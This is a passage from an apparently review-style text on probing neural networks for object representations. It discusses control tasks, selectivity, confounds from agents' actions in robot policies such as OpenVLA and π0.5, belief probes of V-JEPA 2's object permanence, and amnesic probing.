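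If a property hardly varies, a probe for it can have a low R² however many episodes are used. R² compares the probe's error with the spread of the true values, so the same error gives a lower R² when the values are close together. Suppose a probe's typical error for the ball's position is 20 centimetres. If the ball's positions have a standard deviation of one metre, R² is 1 − 0.2²/1², or 0.96. In episodes where the standard deviation is only 25 centimetres, the same error gives an R² of 1 − 0.2²/0.25², or 0.36, even though the agent could remember the ball's position just as well.

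Whether a probe detects object binding also depends on which patches it is tested on. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that probes recognised two patches of the same object 97.5 percent of the time when the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6 percent of the time when it covered 64 or more, mainly because of the distance between patches. In DINOv3, a newer network of the same family, the probe gave nearby patches of an object a 74 percent chance of belonging together, but gave the most distant ones only 50 to 62 percent. Two patches drawn at random from the same object are usually close together, so an overall average hides this decline. A researcher who tested only the opposite ends of large objects would see little sign of binding.

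One badly chosen probe probably doesn't explain the low scores on distant patches, because Singal tried three kinds and all of them showed binding weakening with distance. The size of the drop varied, though. Between near and far pairs in DINOv3, it was 0.19 with one probe and 0.44 with another. Even the probe that Singal calls linear uses products of the two patches' activations, so it would count as quadratic under Li, Salehi and colleagues' definition.

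## How a probe can report an object the agent does not use

A high probe score can also mislead. A probe might identify the correct screen in 95 percent of episodes because it has memorised the training situations, because the activations hold enough detail about the agent's input for a probe to decode almost anything, or because the agent is already on its way to the ball. Even if the activations contain a record of the ball, the agent's actions may not depend on it.

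### When the probe does the learning

Suppose a researcher records the three-cup task in 60 differently decorated rooms, and within any one room the ball always drops behind the same screen. The hidden state might encode only which room the agent is in. A flexible probe could still memorise the right screen for each room and do well on held-out episodes from the same rooms.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. A control task gives the probe labels that it can learn only by memorising. In the example, the researcher would draw a random screen for each room and train a second probe of the same kind on those labels. Then

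selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

If the probe scores 95 percent on the real screens and 93 percent on the random ones, its selectivity is 2 percentage points, so the 95 percent score is almost no evidence that the hidden state encodes the ball.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model. Their probes had to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. In the control task, each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared.

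| Probe | Real labels (percent) | Control labels (percent) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform equally well on the real labels, but the large nonlinear probe also learned most of the random labels, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

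Selectivity can also change which layer seems to encode a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 percent versus 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe memorise.

Other researchers have criticised the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but always has the same label in the control task. The control is therefore a different kind of problem, which a probe solves best by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its probe learned 74.5 percent of the random labels, so it looked the least selective of those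 compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

A control task also has to test for the shortcut the researcher suspects. If the ball always drops at step 5, a probe for whether the ball is hidden can succeed by reading how much time has passed. Assigning random labels to rooms wouldn't reveal this, but shuffling the real labels among episodes at the same time step would. Every episode has the same label at a given step, so the shuffle leaves the labels unchanged and the control probe scores as high as the real one.

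*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control on language models. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting only how early a state is. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than controls whose labels were shuffled within each position, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

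### When the activations reveal almost anything

Even a linear probe, which can memorise relatively little, can score above chance on an untrained network, because such a network computes many random nonlinear functions of its input. With enough of these functions, some weighted sum will approximate almost any smooth property of the input, such as an object's position in an image.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, therefore distinguish two kinds of network that a linear probe can't tell apart. In one, the properties of interest account for most of the variation in the activations. In the other, they are a small part of a much larger collection of features. The paper calls the first kind a linear world model, a narrower use of "world model" than a network that predicts how its environment will change. It defines one by

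f(x) = W z(x) + μ + ε(x), where E‖ε(x)‖² ≤ σ²‖W‖²

Here f(x) is the vector of activations for input x, and z(x) lists the properties, such as objects' positions, transformed so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. W is a table of weights, μ is the average activation vector, and ε(x) is everything else in the activations, which must be uncorrelated with the properties. The sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖², is the variance in the activations that the properties account for. If σ² is small, the activations vary little in other ways.

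The paper proposes three tests. Reverse predictivity measures how well the properties predict all the activations, which is the reverse of what a probe does. Suppose a network has ten independent activations with equal variance, of which two hold a ball's coordinates and eight describe the wallpaper. A linear probe recovers the coordinates with an R² of 1, but the coordinates predict the activations with an R² of only 0.2. Spectral concentration tests whether the directions in which the activations vary most are linear functions of the properties. The transfer test trains a probe on images in one visual style and evaluates it on images in another.

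Kutluozen and colleagues first applied these tests to a small simulated network whose input depended on two properties. The table gives the results with 1,024 hidden units. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training.

| Network | R², properties from activations | R², activations from properties |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained to report the properties | 1.00 | 0.78 |
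| Same, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The ordinary probe could not separate the untrained network from the trained ones, and this was already so with about 100 hidden units.

They then tested DINOv3, a pretrained image network, on cartoon scenes containing four people and two animals. Linear probes recovered the figures' positions with an average R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for an untrained copy, which rose to 0.66 when the probe was better tuned. Predicting the activations from the positions gave an R² of only 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for the untrained copy. When the visual style changed, the correlation between the probes' predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. Training had clearly added information about positions, but positions explained only a small part of the variance in the activations. In larger versions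 of DINOv3, positions were easier to decode but explained an even smaller share of that variance.

These tests measure how a network organises its activations, so a low score doesn't mean the information is useless. A policy could steer using only two activations out of ten. Kutluozen and colleagues also note that a property encoded accurately along a curve would still score low.

A probe on random features can recover only what the input contains, so in the cup task it can't recover the ball's position from the current image alone. But an untrained recurrent network also mixes earlier images into its hidden state, which might retain information about the drop for several steps. The comparison with an untrained copy therefore matters for agents with memory too.

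Comparison with an untrained network won't identify information left over from an earlier stage of training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. In one design, probes could still tell past from present tense in new sentences with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent when the networks' training sentences had varied in tense and 50 percent for guessing.

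Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the same design started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. Vision-language-action models also start from networks pretrained on images and text, so they may carry much information about the objects in view that never affects their movements.

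### Reading the ball from the agent's position

Agents pose a problem that sentences and still images don't. Once an agent walks towards a cup, its position and heading reveal where it expects to find the ball and, if the agent is usually right, where the ball is.

Consider a probe that always names the screen the agent is approaching. The table shows how often it would be right about the ball.

| Agent | All episodes | Successful episodes | Failed episodes |
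|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the ball 80 percent of the time | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Picks a ramp at random | 33% | 100% | 0% |

The middle column is the most misleading. Researchers often record only successful episodes, in which the agent is always at the correct screen, so even an agent that guesses would appear to encode the ball's position perfectly. The usual precautions don't catch this. A linear probe can still read the agent's position, and held-out episodes show the same pattern. An untrained agent that wanders at random would score much lower, which would seem to confirm the result, unless the researcher also kept only its successes.

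Failed episodes are more informative than successful ones. If a probe trained on all episodes still predicts the right screen when the agent goes to the wrong one, the probe must be using something besides the agent's position. If it predicts the wrong screen, the result is ambiguous, because the probe could be reading either the agent's position or an incorrect memory of where the ball fell.

Probing before the agent moves removes this confound if the agent held still during the drop. The agent's plan can still be a confound, because it may be in the activations before the first step and is just as closely tied to the ball.

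A probe trained on a robot policy can easily use the position of the robot's hand to estimate the position of a nearby object. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, and recovered the hand's position with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00. When the hand is just above a mug, its position is also a close estimate of the mug's position.

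The problem gets worse over time, because the agent changes what the researcher is trying to decode. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe a loop in which a robot's activations influence its action, the action alters the physical state, and the new state shapes the next activations. Suppose a robot plans to put a mug on the right side of a table, and twenty steps later it has done so. A probe could then recover the mug's position from the plan alone, even if the network had stopped registering the mug.

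Jeong and colleagues argue that a probe for the present state misses how a quantity will change under different actions. They propose probes whose weights depend on a sequence of actions, u:

predicted future value = λ(x) · γ(u)

Here λ(x) is the vector of activations in state x, and γ(u) is the set of weights for the actions u. A researcher could use the same activations to predict where the mug would end up after a push to the left and after a push to the right. Because the researcher chooses the pushes, the probe is less likely to get both predictions from the robot's own plan. On a version of OpenVLA, linear probes of this kind were competitive with more flexible ones. These probes test what can be predicted from the activations, but the policy may not use that information when it acts.

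### Replaying the same steps without the object

An older experiment directly held the agent's actions constant. In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play a form of hide-and-seek in simulated kitchens and living rooms. One agent hid an object, such as a cup or a loaf of bread, and another had to find it. Weihs and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the seeker's hidden state showed that it had seen the object.

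They let the seeker search until it was about to announce that it had found the object. They then replaced the announcement with a single turn to the left or right and made the object vanish. The seeker chose its next four steps itself. They saved its hidden state after the turn and after each of these steps, as examples of having seen the object.

The comparison run replayed the same episode with the seeker forced to take exactly the same actions, but with the object invisible throughout. The seeker had the same position and heading at each step, so a probe couldn't use these or its past actions to tell the two cases apart.

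The probe could still decode from the hidden state whether the seeker had seen the object. This is good evidence that the hidden state carried a trace of the earlier sighting, but weaker evidence of object permanence, because the network might keep a fading trace of a recent image without representing the object as still there. The probe also did not test whether the hidden state recorded the object's location.

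Weihs and colleagues also looked for an effect on behaviour, and found that a seeker that had seen the object was more likely than a control agent to turn back towards it. Its log-odds of turning back rather than the other way were 0.08 higher (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.10). If the control agent turned back half the time, the seeker would do so 52 percent of the time. The effect is real but tiny, so most of what the seeker did next didn't depend on the sighting, and you couldn't tell that from a probe's accuracy alone.

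In another test, an object moved behind a row of books, and a probe predicted whether the object was at a given place in the image. The probe was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the best alternative and 50 percent for guessing. The alternatives included a copy of the agent with random weights.

A third test shows how actions can reveal the answer. The hider moved an object either into a container or behind it, and a probe was used to predict which. Putting the object behind the container took more forward movement, so the number of steps could be enough for a correct prediction. Weihs and colleagues therefore included a probe that received only the step count. The probe using the hider's hidden state was 71.5 percent accurate, and none of the alternatives, including the step count, exceeded 63.4 percent.

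### Object states in OpenVLA

Few probing experiments on robot policies have such controls. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on all 33 sets of hidden activations in OpenVLA's language model. The robot had to pick up one of two black bowls and put it on a plate. The probes predicted whether statements about objects, such as "the bowl is on the plate", and statements about actions, such as "the robot is holding the bowl" or "the robot should move towards the plate", were true.

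Accuracy was above 90 percent in most layers for both kinds of statement. Lu and colleagues did not find the pattern they had expected, in which objects would be easier to decode in early layers and actions in later ones.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the probes' task was probably easy because most statements about objects hardly varied. Apart from the two bowls, every object started in the same place in all ten tasks, and the robot always had to put a bowl on the plate. The researchers removed statements that were true in fewer than 1 percent or more than 99 percent of the training frames, but a probe could still score 95 percent on a statement that was true in 5 percent of frames by always answering "false".

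The recordings have the same problem as the middle column of the cup table. Lu and colleagues collected five successful episodes for each task and discarded the failures. In a successful episode, a closed gripper above the table nearly always holds the bowl, so a probe could predict whether the robot is holding the bowl from the gripper's position and whether it is closed.

The experiment doesn't show whether OpenVLA uses any of these object states, because Lu and colleagues didn't change the activations to see whether the robot's movements changed. They wanted to monitor the robot by passing the probes' outputs to a separate reasoning program. Such a monitor can be useful even if the policy ignores the information the probes read. But if the probe relies on the gripper, it could keep reporting that the robot holds the bowl after the bowl has slipped out, a failure the monitor should catch.

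### Told to pick up the milk

Jin and colleagues changed the requested object and measured OpenVLA's movements. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on four other robot policies and recorded which object each robot went for. Two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, are vision-language-action models. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, also learn to predict future camera images.

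The simulated tests used LIBERO-Object, a set of tasks in which a robot puts a named grocery item into a basket. Jiang and colleagues kept the scene and the robot's starting position the same and changed only the name, for example from "ketchup" to "milk". The new target was always visible and within reach. They repeated the test with two of the policies on a real robot, in six scenes. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot went for each object and the percentage in which it completed the task with that object.

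| Policy and setting | Went for new target | Completed with new target | Went for original | Completed with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

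With the original instructions, all four policies succeeded in at least 98 percent of the simulated tasks, so an ordinary test would suggest that they follow instructions almost perfectly. With changed instructions, the robots still handled objects well but usually took the wrong one.

Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, averaged over the words of the instruction. On held-out cases, the probes identified the newly requested object almost perfectly, both in simulation and on the real robot's scenes. Taken alone, these scores could also mislead a researcher into thinking that the policies used the request to choose which object to fetch.

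The probes had an easy task, however. Every instruction used the same sentence with a different object name, and the probes read the activations for that sentence, so a linear probe on the raw words would have done just as well. The result shows that the network still had the name at the probed layers, but not that it had connected "milk" to the carton in the image, which is what the robot needed to do. Jiang and colleagues say that their probes establish neither this connection nor any effect on behaviour.

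Instructions can still affect whether a robot succeeds, even when they don't determine which object it picks up. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success at the original LIBERO-Object task fell from 98.2 to 64.9 percent, and LingBot-VA's from 99.6 to 49.2. FastWAM still completed the original task 87 percent of the time. On another set of tasks, whose goals differ, unrelated sentences reduced every policy's success to 12 percent or less.

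To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the movements through attention. In LIBERO, the instruction's share was 26 to 28 percent for π0.5 and 19 to 23 percent for GR00T N1.7, less than that of the dominant visual or robot-state inputs. In one example, they changed the target from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but π0.5's attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up. They also found that fine-tuning on the robot tasks made the activations vary more with the scene and less with the requested object, although probes could still recover both.

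The training data may explain these findings. Many robot datasets repeatedly pair each scene with the same target, so a policy can learn to identify the target from the scene alone, and training does little to make it use the object's name. But the evidence is correlational, and Jiang and colleagues state that they have not established a causal mechanism.

π0.5 does not inherently fail this way. In the patching experiments with apples and bananas, it used the noun to choose where to reach, and Buurmeijer and colleagues could change which object it picked up by shifting its activations. Fine-tuning on scenes with fixed targets may explain the difference. Testing that would require fine-tuning the same model on scenes where the requested object varies, which Jiang and colleagues did not do.

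## One hidden object measured in several ways

Different measurements of the same hidden object can produce very different results. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured what information V-JEPA 2, a network that predicts missing parts of videos, retains about a hidden ball. By one measure it loses the ball within 0.27 seconds, but by another its output still depends on the ball almost three seconds later.

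Agents can plan with a network of this kind. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the network on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze part of it and used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a new version, V-JEPA 2-AC, which takes a robot's actions as input. Robot arms in two laboratories used its predictions to pick up and place objects. Xie and Alanwar tested the original version, which doesn't take actions as input, so a robot planning with V-JEPA 2-AC might not lose the ball in the same way.

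### How V-JEPA 2 fills in a gap

V-JEPA 2 divides a video into blocks that are 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames long. During training, a mask removes many of these blocks. The encoder turns each remaining block into a vector, using information from the other remaining blocks, both earlier and later. The predictor receives these vectors and the positions of the missing blocks, and estimates a vector for each missing block. Training brings these estimates closer to the vectors that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the complete video.

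V-JEPA 2 predicts the missing region as vectors rather than as an image, so we need a way to interpret those vectors to tell whether the prediction includes a ball.

### The belief probe

Xie and Alanwar rendered simple scenes in which a ball moves along a row at constant speed. Halfway through, each scene splits into two versions, one in which the ball carries on and one in which it vanishes. The versions differ only in the strip along the ball's path. From the split onward, the researchers removed that strip from the encoder's input, so both versions gave the same input and the predictor had to fill in the strip.

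They then ran the encoder on each complete version and checked which result the prediction was closer to where the ball should be. They call this a belief probe, and P(present) is the share of 60 scenes in which the prediction was closer to the version with the ball. The probe is a fixed rule rather than a trained classifier, and P(present) is not a probability that the network assigns.

This rule ignores how much closer the prediction is, so they also calculated a signed distance:

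e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

Here ẑ is the prediction, z_present and z_absent are the encoder's vectors for the versions with and without the ball, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two vectors. The score e is 1 if the prediction matches z_present exactly, −1 if it matches z_absent exactly, and 0 if it is equally far from both. Suppose the prediction is 97 units from z_present and 100 from z_absent, and those two vectors are 60 units apart. Then e is 3/60, or 0.05, so the scene counts as "present" even though the prediction is far from both versions.

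A predictor that filled the strip with plain background would always count as "absent", so 50 percent is the wrong baseline. The researchers therefore repeated the test with no ball in the scene. In the exit control, a ball on the same row rolled out of the frame just as the hiding began. They also scored a copy of the last visible vectors, which is what a network would produce if it froze its last view.

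In a second set of scenes, an opaque box closes over the ball, then either stays still or slides, and opens 0.53 to 2.93 seconds later. The predictor has to fill in what the open box contains. In the control scenes, either the box never held a ball or the ball leaves the frame as the box closes.

### Which result to believe

The table gives results in percent for ViT-H, the middle of three sizes of V-JEPA 2. The first four rows give the share of scenes counted as containing the ball. The last row gives a probe's accuracy at telling ball scenes from the exit control, where guessing would score 50. The box slid along with the ball.

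| Measurement | Moving ball, 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | Box, after 0.53 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief probe | 92 | 0 | 18 | 5 |
| Belief probe, no ball ever shown | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Belief probe on a copy of the last view | 98 | 100 | 92 | 37 |
| Encoder's probe on the prediction | 68 | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| New probe fitted to the prediction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The encoder did much better. A linear probe on its vectors detected a visible ball every time, and told whether a closed box contained a ball with 91 to 100 percent accuracy for 3.5 seconds. The information was therefore available to the predictor. But the encoder processes the whole clip at once, so its vectors for the closed box can draw on the frames in which the ball went in. If those frames were no longer in the clip, the vectors might no longer encode what the box contains, so this result doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 remembers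 hidden objects.

The belief probe's drop from 92 to 0 percent shows that the prediction soon looks more like an empty strip than like a ball, but it doesn't show that nothing of the ball remains. Over the same 0.27 seconds, e only moved from +0.014 to −0.030, which was enough to cross zero in almost every scene.

Without a ball, e was −0.094 at 0.27 seconds, so the prediction still contained a trace of the ball when there had been one. The difference lasted to the end of the test, at 3.47 seconds. Because prediction errors of any kind push e towards zero, the researchers also measured how far the prediction lay along the line from the empty version (0) to the version with the ball (1). At 0.53 seconds this was 0.43, compared with 0.14 when there had been no ball and 0.87 for a copy of the last view. The exit control scored between 0.15 and 0.19, so the trace depends on where the ball should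 be and not just on the scene having contained one. The trace is weak, since a copy of the last view would preserve more of the ball.

The researchers had measured the encoder with a trained probe and the predictor with a distance rule, so the gap between the two might have come from the difference in method. To check, they applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output. It detected the ball in 2 percent of closed-box scenes after 0.53 seconds and in none after longer delays, so the difference in method didn't create the gap. Taken alone, this low detection rate could reflect false negatives, because the predictor might encode the ball in a form that the encoder's probe can't read.

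The probe fitted to the predictor's own output checks for this. It separated ball scenes from both controls with 99 to 100 percent accuracy at every delay, so the output clearly depends on what happened to the ball. But the ball in the exit control was last visible at the edge of the frame, so the probe could succeed by detecting where the ball had been, even if the output did not predict that a ball was present now. A researcher who ran only this probe might report nearly perfect object permanence without ruling this out.

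Xie and Alanwar emphasise the belief probe's decision because it is what another system reading the prediction would get. That seems right for a planner that compares predictions with a goal image, but a policy trained on the predictor's output might learn to use the trace.

### When the predictor keeps the ball

A stationary ball should be easier, because the predictor doesn't have to predict where it has gone. ViT-H kept the ball in 41 percent of scenes on average from 0.53 seconds on, but the largest version did so in only 13 percent. Copying the last view would have kept it in about 98 percent.

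One possible reason is that the predictor fills gaps mostly from what surrounds them at the same moment. When the researchers made the ball visible again in the last four frames, P(present) rose only in the step just before those frames, from 0 to 15 percent.

A test closer to the network's training supports this explanation. V-JEPA 2 was trained with masks that hide the same areas, about 90 percent of the picture, in every frame, whereas the belief probe leaves most of the picture visible. When the researchers masked a block ahead of the ball in every frame and hid 90 percent of the rest, ViT-H kept the ball in 87 to 100 percent of scenes for 1.1 seconds. With no ball, the rate was 70 percent at first and then 2 percent. The other two model sizes still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds. So ViT-H can keep track of a moving ball when little else is visible, although the main test alone would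 have suggested that it can't.

### False memories in VideoMAE and Cosmos

The researchers ran similar tests on two other kinds of video model, and in both cases a control exposed a misleading result.

VideoMAE reconstructs missing pixels after rescaling each patch to remove its average brightness and contrast. With a plain red ball, the test detected a ball in 73 to 100 percent of scenes where none had been visible, because a patch inside a plain ball has no contrast and a featureless reconstruction matches it. Giving the ball a checked pattern removed the problem. The large VideoMAE then kept track of the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds, and the smaller versions didn't keep track of it at all.

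Cosmos-Predict1-4B divides a video into tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. For the moment when the box opens, the researchers subtracted the log-likelihood of the tokens for an empty box from that of the tokens for a ball. They then subtracted the same difference in a control. A positive result, in nats, means that Cosmos gave the ball a higher likelihood, relative to the empty box, than it did in the control.

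| Box | Hidden for | Compared with a box that never held a ball | Compared with a ball that left the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |

Cosmos's memory of a ball in a stationary box held up under both controls, but its apparent memory of a ball in a moving box passed only the first. In the exit control, a ball that had rolled out of the frame raised the likelihood of finding one in the moving box at least as much as a ball that had gone into the box. Cosmos predicted a ball somewhere in the scene, but had not connected it to the moving box.

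### Teaching the predictor about boxes

The predictor's failure was easy to fix with training, at least in these scenes. Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered clips in which a ball enters a box that later opens. P(present) for a moving box rose from at most 5 percent to 100 percent at every delay, and both controls stayed at zero. With natural video as the background, P(present) was 85 to 97 percent.

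They describe what the predictor learned as a prior, a standing expectation that things stay where they should be. When the last frames showed that the ball was gone from its path, this predictor still filled in a ball in 65 to 100 percent of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds. For another predictor, trained on natural video with areas masked from some moment onwards, that rate fell to 5 percent within 0.8 seconds.

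The training also raised the network's score on IntPhys, a benchmark of paired videos in which one shows a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as a ball that never comes out from behind a screen. Like the infant looking studies, IntPhys measures surprise, here as prediction error. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, reported that the original V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs. They took their results as evidence that V-JEPA understands object permanence, among other things.

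To find out what raises the score, Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor on three other sets of rendered scenes. The table shows results for ViT-H in percent. One scoring rule gives the predictor two earlier frames, and the other uses the lowest surprise over several context lengths.

| Extra training | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise | Belief: moving ball, 1.07 s | Belief: ball in a box |
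|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 70.0 | 3 | 0–17 |
| Boxes that open | 93.3 | 91.4 | not reported | 100 |
| Moving objects, no box task | 94.3 | 93.3 | 88 | 0–30 |
| Objects that never move | 93.8 | 90.6 | 18 | 0–30 |
| Objects that jump at random | 88.7 | 91.0 | 58 | 0–30 |

The box task can't explain the gain, because training without it raised the benchmark score at least as much, even though it left the predictor unable to keep track of a ball in a box. A higher score also doesn't mean the predictor is better at keeping track of a moving ball. With two frames of context, the predictor trained on objects that never move scored five points higher than the one trained on objects that jump, but it was much worse at keeping track of a moving ball. Training on jumping objects may make the predictor give a weaker surprise signal when it sees an impossible jump. Part of the gain probably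 also comes from exposure to rendered scenes.

The two measures diverged even further in an experiment where researchers added a coin to videos of real open palms before the hand closed. Here the encoder itself lost the object. A probe detected the coin with 75 to 89 percent accuracy in an open palm but only 56 to 59 percent once the hand had closed. Training the predictor alone taught it a shortcut. It predicted a coin in 75 percent of clips where the hand had closed over one, and in all clips where someone had taken the coin away before the hand closed.

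After training that updated the encoder and included examples of removed coins, the network predicted a coin in all eight held-out clips that should have had one, and in none of the clips without one. But its IntPhys score fell to about 29 percent, well below chance. A researcher who relied on the benchmark would have concluded that the network had become worse at tracking hidden objects.

### How far the results reach

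All the belief curves come from one renderer, with the ball moving at one speed along one row. With 60 scenes at each time point, a value near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Xie and Alanwar did not run the two-version test on real videos of objects passing behind things, so the loss within 0.3 seconds has so far been shown only in simple synthetic scenes. The box training used the same renderer as the test, so a score of 100 percent is less impressive.

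Under the lowest-surprise rule, ViT-H scores 70.0 percent on their version of IntPhys, while published scores for V-JEPA models range from 87 to 98 percent. The disagreement between scoring rules could therefore come from their implementation. That wouldn't explain why a predictor can score 94 percent and still lose track of a ball in a box, since that happened under the two-frame rule.

### Other video models and hidden objects

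*Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) reports a similar disagreement between probes of FloWM, a world model that does take an agent's actions as input. FloWM stores a map of the floor around the agent, with 256 numbers for each cell. After receiving 70 frames of coloured blocks sliding around a room, it had to predict the next 70 from the agent's actions alone. The researchers probed the same frozen map in two ways.

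| Probe | Blocks that would be in view | Blocks out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one cell at a time | 95.7% | 66.1% |
| Convolutional, whole map | 96.5% | 88.6% |

The linear probe finds a block only if the map stores it in the block's own cell. The convolutional probe has about 7 million parameters for each block colour and can combine information across the map, so it may compute some of the positions itself. FloWM receives no frames during the prediction phase, but it writes its own predicted images back into the part of the map that would be in view. This probably sharpens the record there, so the higher scores for blocks in view don't reflect memory alone.

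Unlike V-JEPA 2, FloWM keeps track of moving objects for a long time, but it has five velocities built into its design. When some blocks moved diagonally, which none of the five velocities covers, the convolutional probe found only 3.5 percent of those that were out of view.

Researchers also disagree about video generators. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) probed the activations of three generators as they processed possible and impossible videos. Linear probes on the best of them, Wan, classified 81 percent of videos correctly, although such generators often produce impossible events. Probes on the compressed videos that the generators take as input classified only 50 percent correctly, so Esmati and colleagues concluded that the generators construct the information about whether a video is possible internally.

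In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) showed that the information was already in Wan's input. Linear probes on the compressed videos picked the impossible video from a pair 50 to 54 percent of the time. But a linear probe was right 78 percent of the time when Ghorbani gave it the absolute size of the change between frames in each part of the picture.

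This could help if, for example, a vanishing object lowers some number by 5 and an appearing object raises it by 5. No weighted sum can give both events a high score, but the absolute change is 5 in each case. The generator may still make the information easier to use, because Ghorbani's best probe classified only 62 percent of single videos correctly.

Other studies judge only the videos that models produce. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested video generators by prompting them to show a process, such as water filling a cup, and to block the view partway through. For Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process moved forward in 84.6 percent of videos when it stayed visible, but in only 17.4 percent when the view was blocked. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 9,600 videos by 23 models. When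 the camera turned away and came back, the object was usually in the same state as when the camera turned away.

Xie and Alanwar saw this freezing inside V-JEPA 2 after they trained its predictor with areas masked from some moment onwards. In 77 percent of scenes, its prediction at 0.8 seconds was closest to a ball that had stopped where it was last visible. In 18 percent, it was closest to a ball that had kept moving. A network like this would do well on any test where the hidden object stays still.

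An error in a generated video can't show whether the model lacked the information or failed to use it. *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (2026) reports that some generators still have earlier content among their stored activations but can't reliably retrieve it. Storing more of the past wouldn't be enough to fix this problem.

Training can improve the videos too. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 150 kinds of animated scene, including one in which two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places. They fine-tuned a model on these scenes, and human raters ranked it third of 14 in a test drawn from the same 150 kinds. As with V-JEPA 2 and the boxes, we can't tell from the ranking whether the model learned to follow hidden objects in general or what usually happens in these scenes.

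## How to test what guides the agent, and when a null result shows absence

Xie and Alanwar measured what V-JEPA 2's predictions contain, but a robot planning with those predictions might act on only part of them. To find out what guides an agent, we have to change some of the information inside it and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. These tests can also go wrong, and a probe that finds nothing is even harder to interpret.

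### Erasing a property

Amnesic probing erases a property that a probe can decode, then checks whether the network does its job any worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried it on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and removed the directions it used. For a single direction, this is

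h′ = h − (w · h)w

Here h is the vector of activations and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a linear probe could do little better than always predicting the most common label.

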